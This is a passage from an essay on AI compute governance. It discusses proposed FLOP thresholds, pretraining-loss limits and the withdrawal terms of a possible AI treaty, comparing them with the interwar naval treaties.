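Anthropic's Sam McCandlish drew a narrower conclusion, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He thought a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss some capable models, and that regulators should lower it to 10²⁵ for large developers. He also wanted them to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Exceeding the lower threshold would bring a model under regulation but would not ban it.

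Drafters have suggested several ways to keep a limit up to date. Miotti would have countries review the threshold at least once a year. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower it when a model reached a known level of ability with less compute than before. Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict the research that makes training more efficient, because otherwise the limit might eventually have to cover home computers. Such a restriction would be much harder to negotiate than a numerical limit, and no naval treaty tried to stop engineers from designing better ships.

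Another possibility is to measure the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which is used after pretraining to teach models skills such as coding.

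### Leaving an agreement

Finke surveyed eight earlier treaties, including the Washington Treaty, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly covered what happened when one country wanted to leave. For AI, Finke recommends an initial fixed period, after which a new organisation would decide what had to happen before countries could relax the limits. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances.

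If limits run for a fixed period, everyone can prepare for the date they end. Finke warns that developers might spend the last months getting ready for rapid expansion. The naval powers faced this problem in 1931 over French plans for replacement ships.

Finke suggests four months' notice for early withdrawal, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. This is meant to give members time to leave and stay ahead if a country outside the treaty starts building one. But a member that already has the data centre doesn't need time to build it. Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty, and still had to build its new battleships after the treaty expired. A country with 100,000 chips could leave an AI treaty and finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a month.

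A cap on each run does not lengthen that month, because countries can keep adding chips while they obey it. Limits by use do not lengthen it either, because a departing country can immediately switch chips from serving customers to training. A limit on the whole stock would help, because the same run would take almost ten months with 10,000 chips instead of 100,000. Scher and colleagues give their council the power to cap chip production for this reason. They do not propose destroying existing chips, because they think inspectors could monitor them and the extra warning might not justify losing the chips' ordinary uses.
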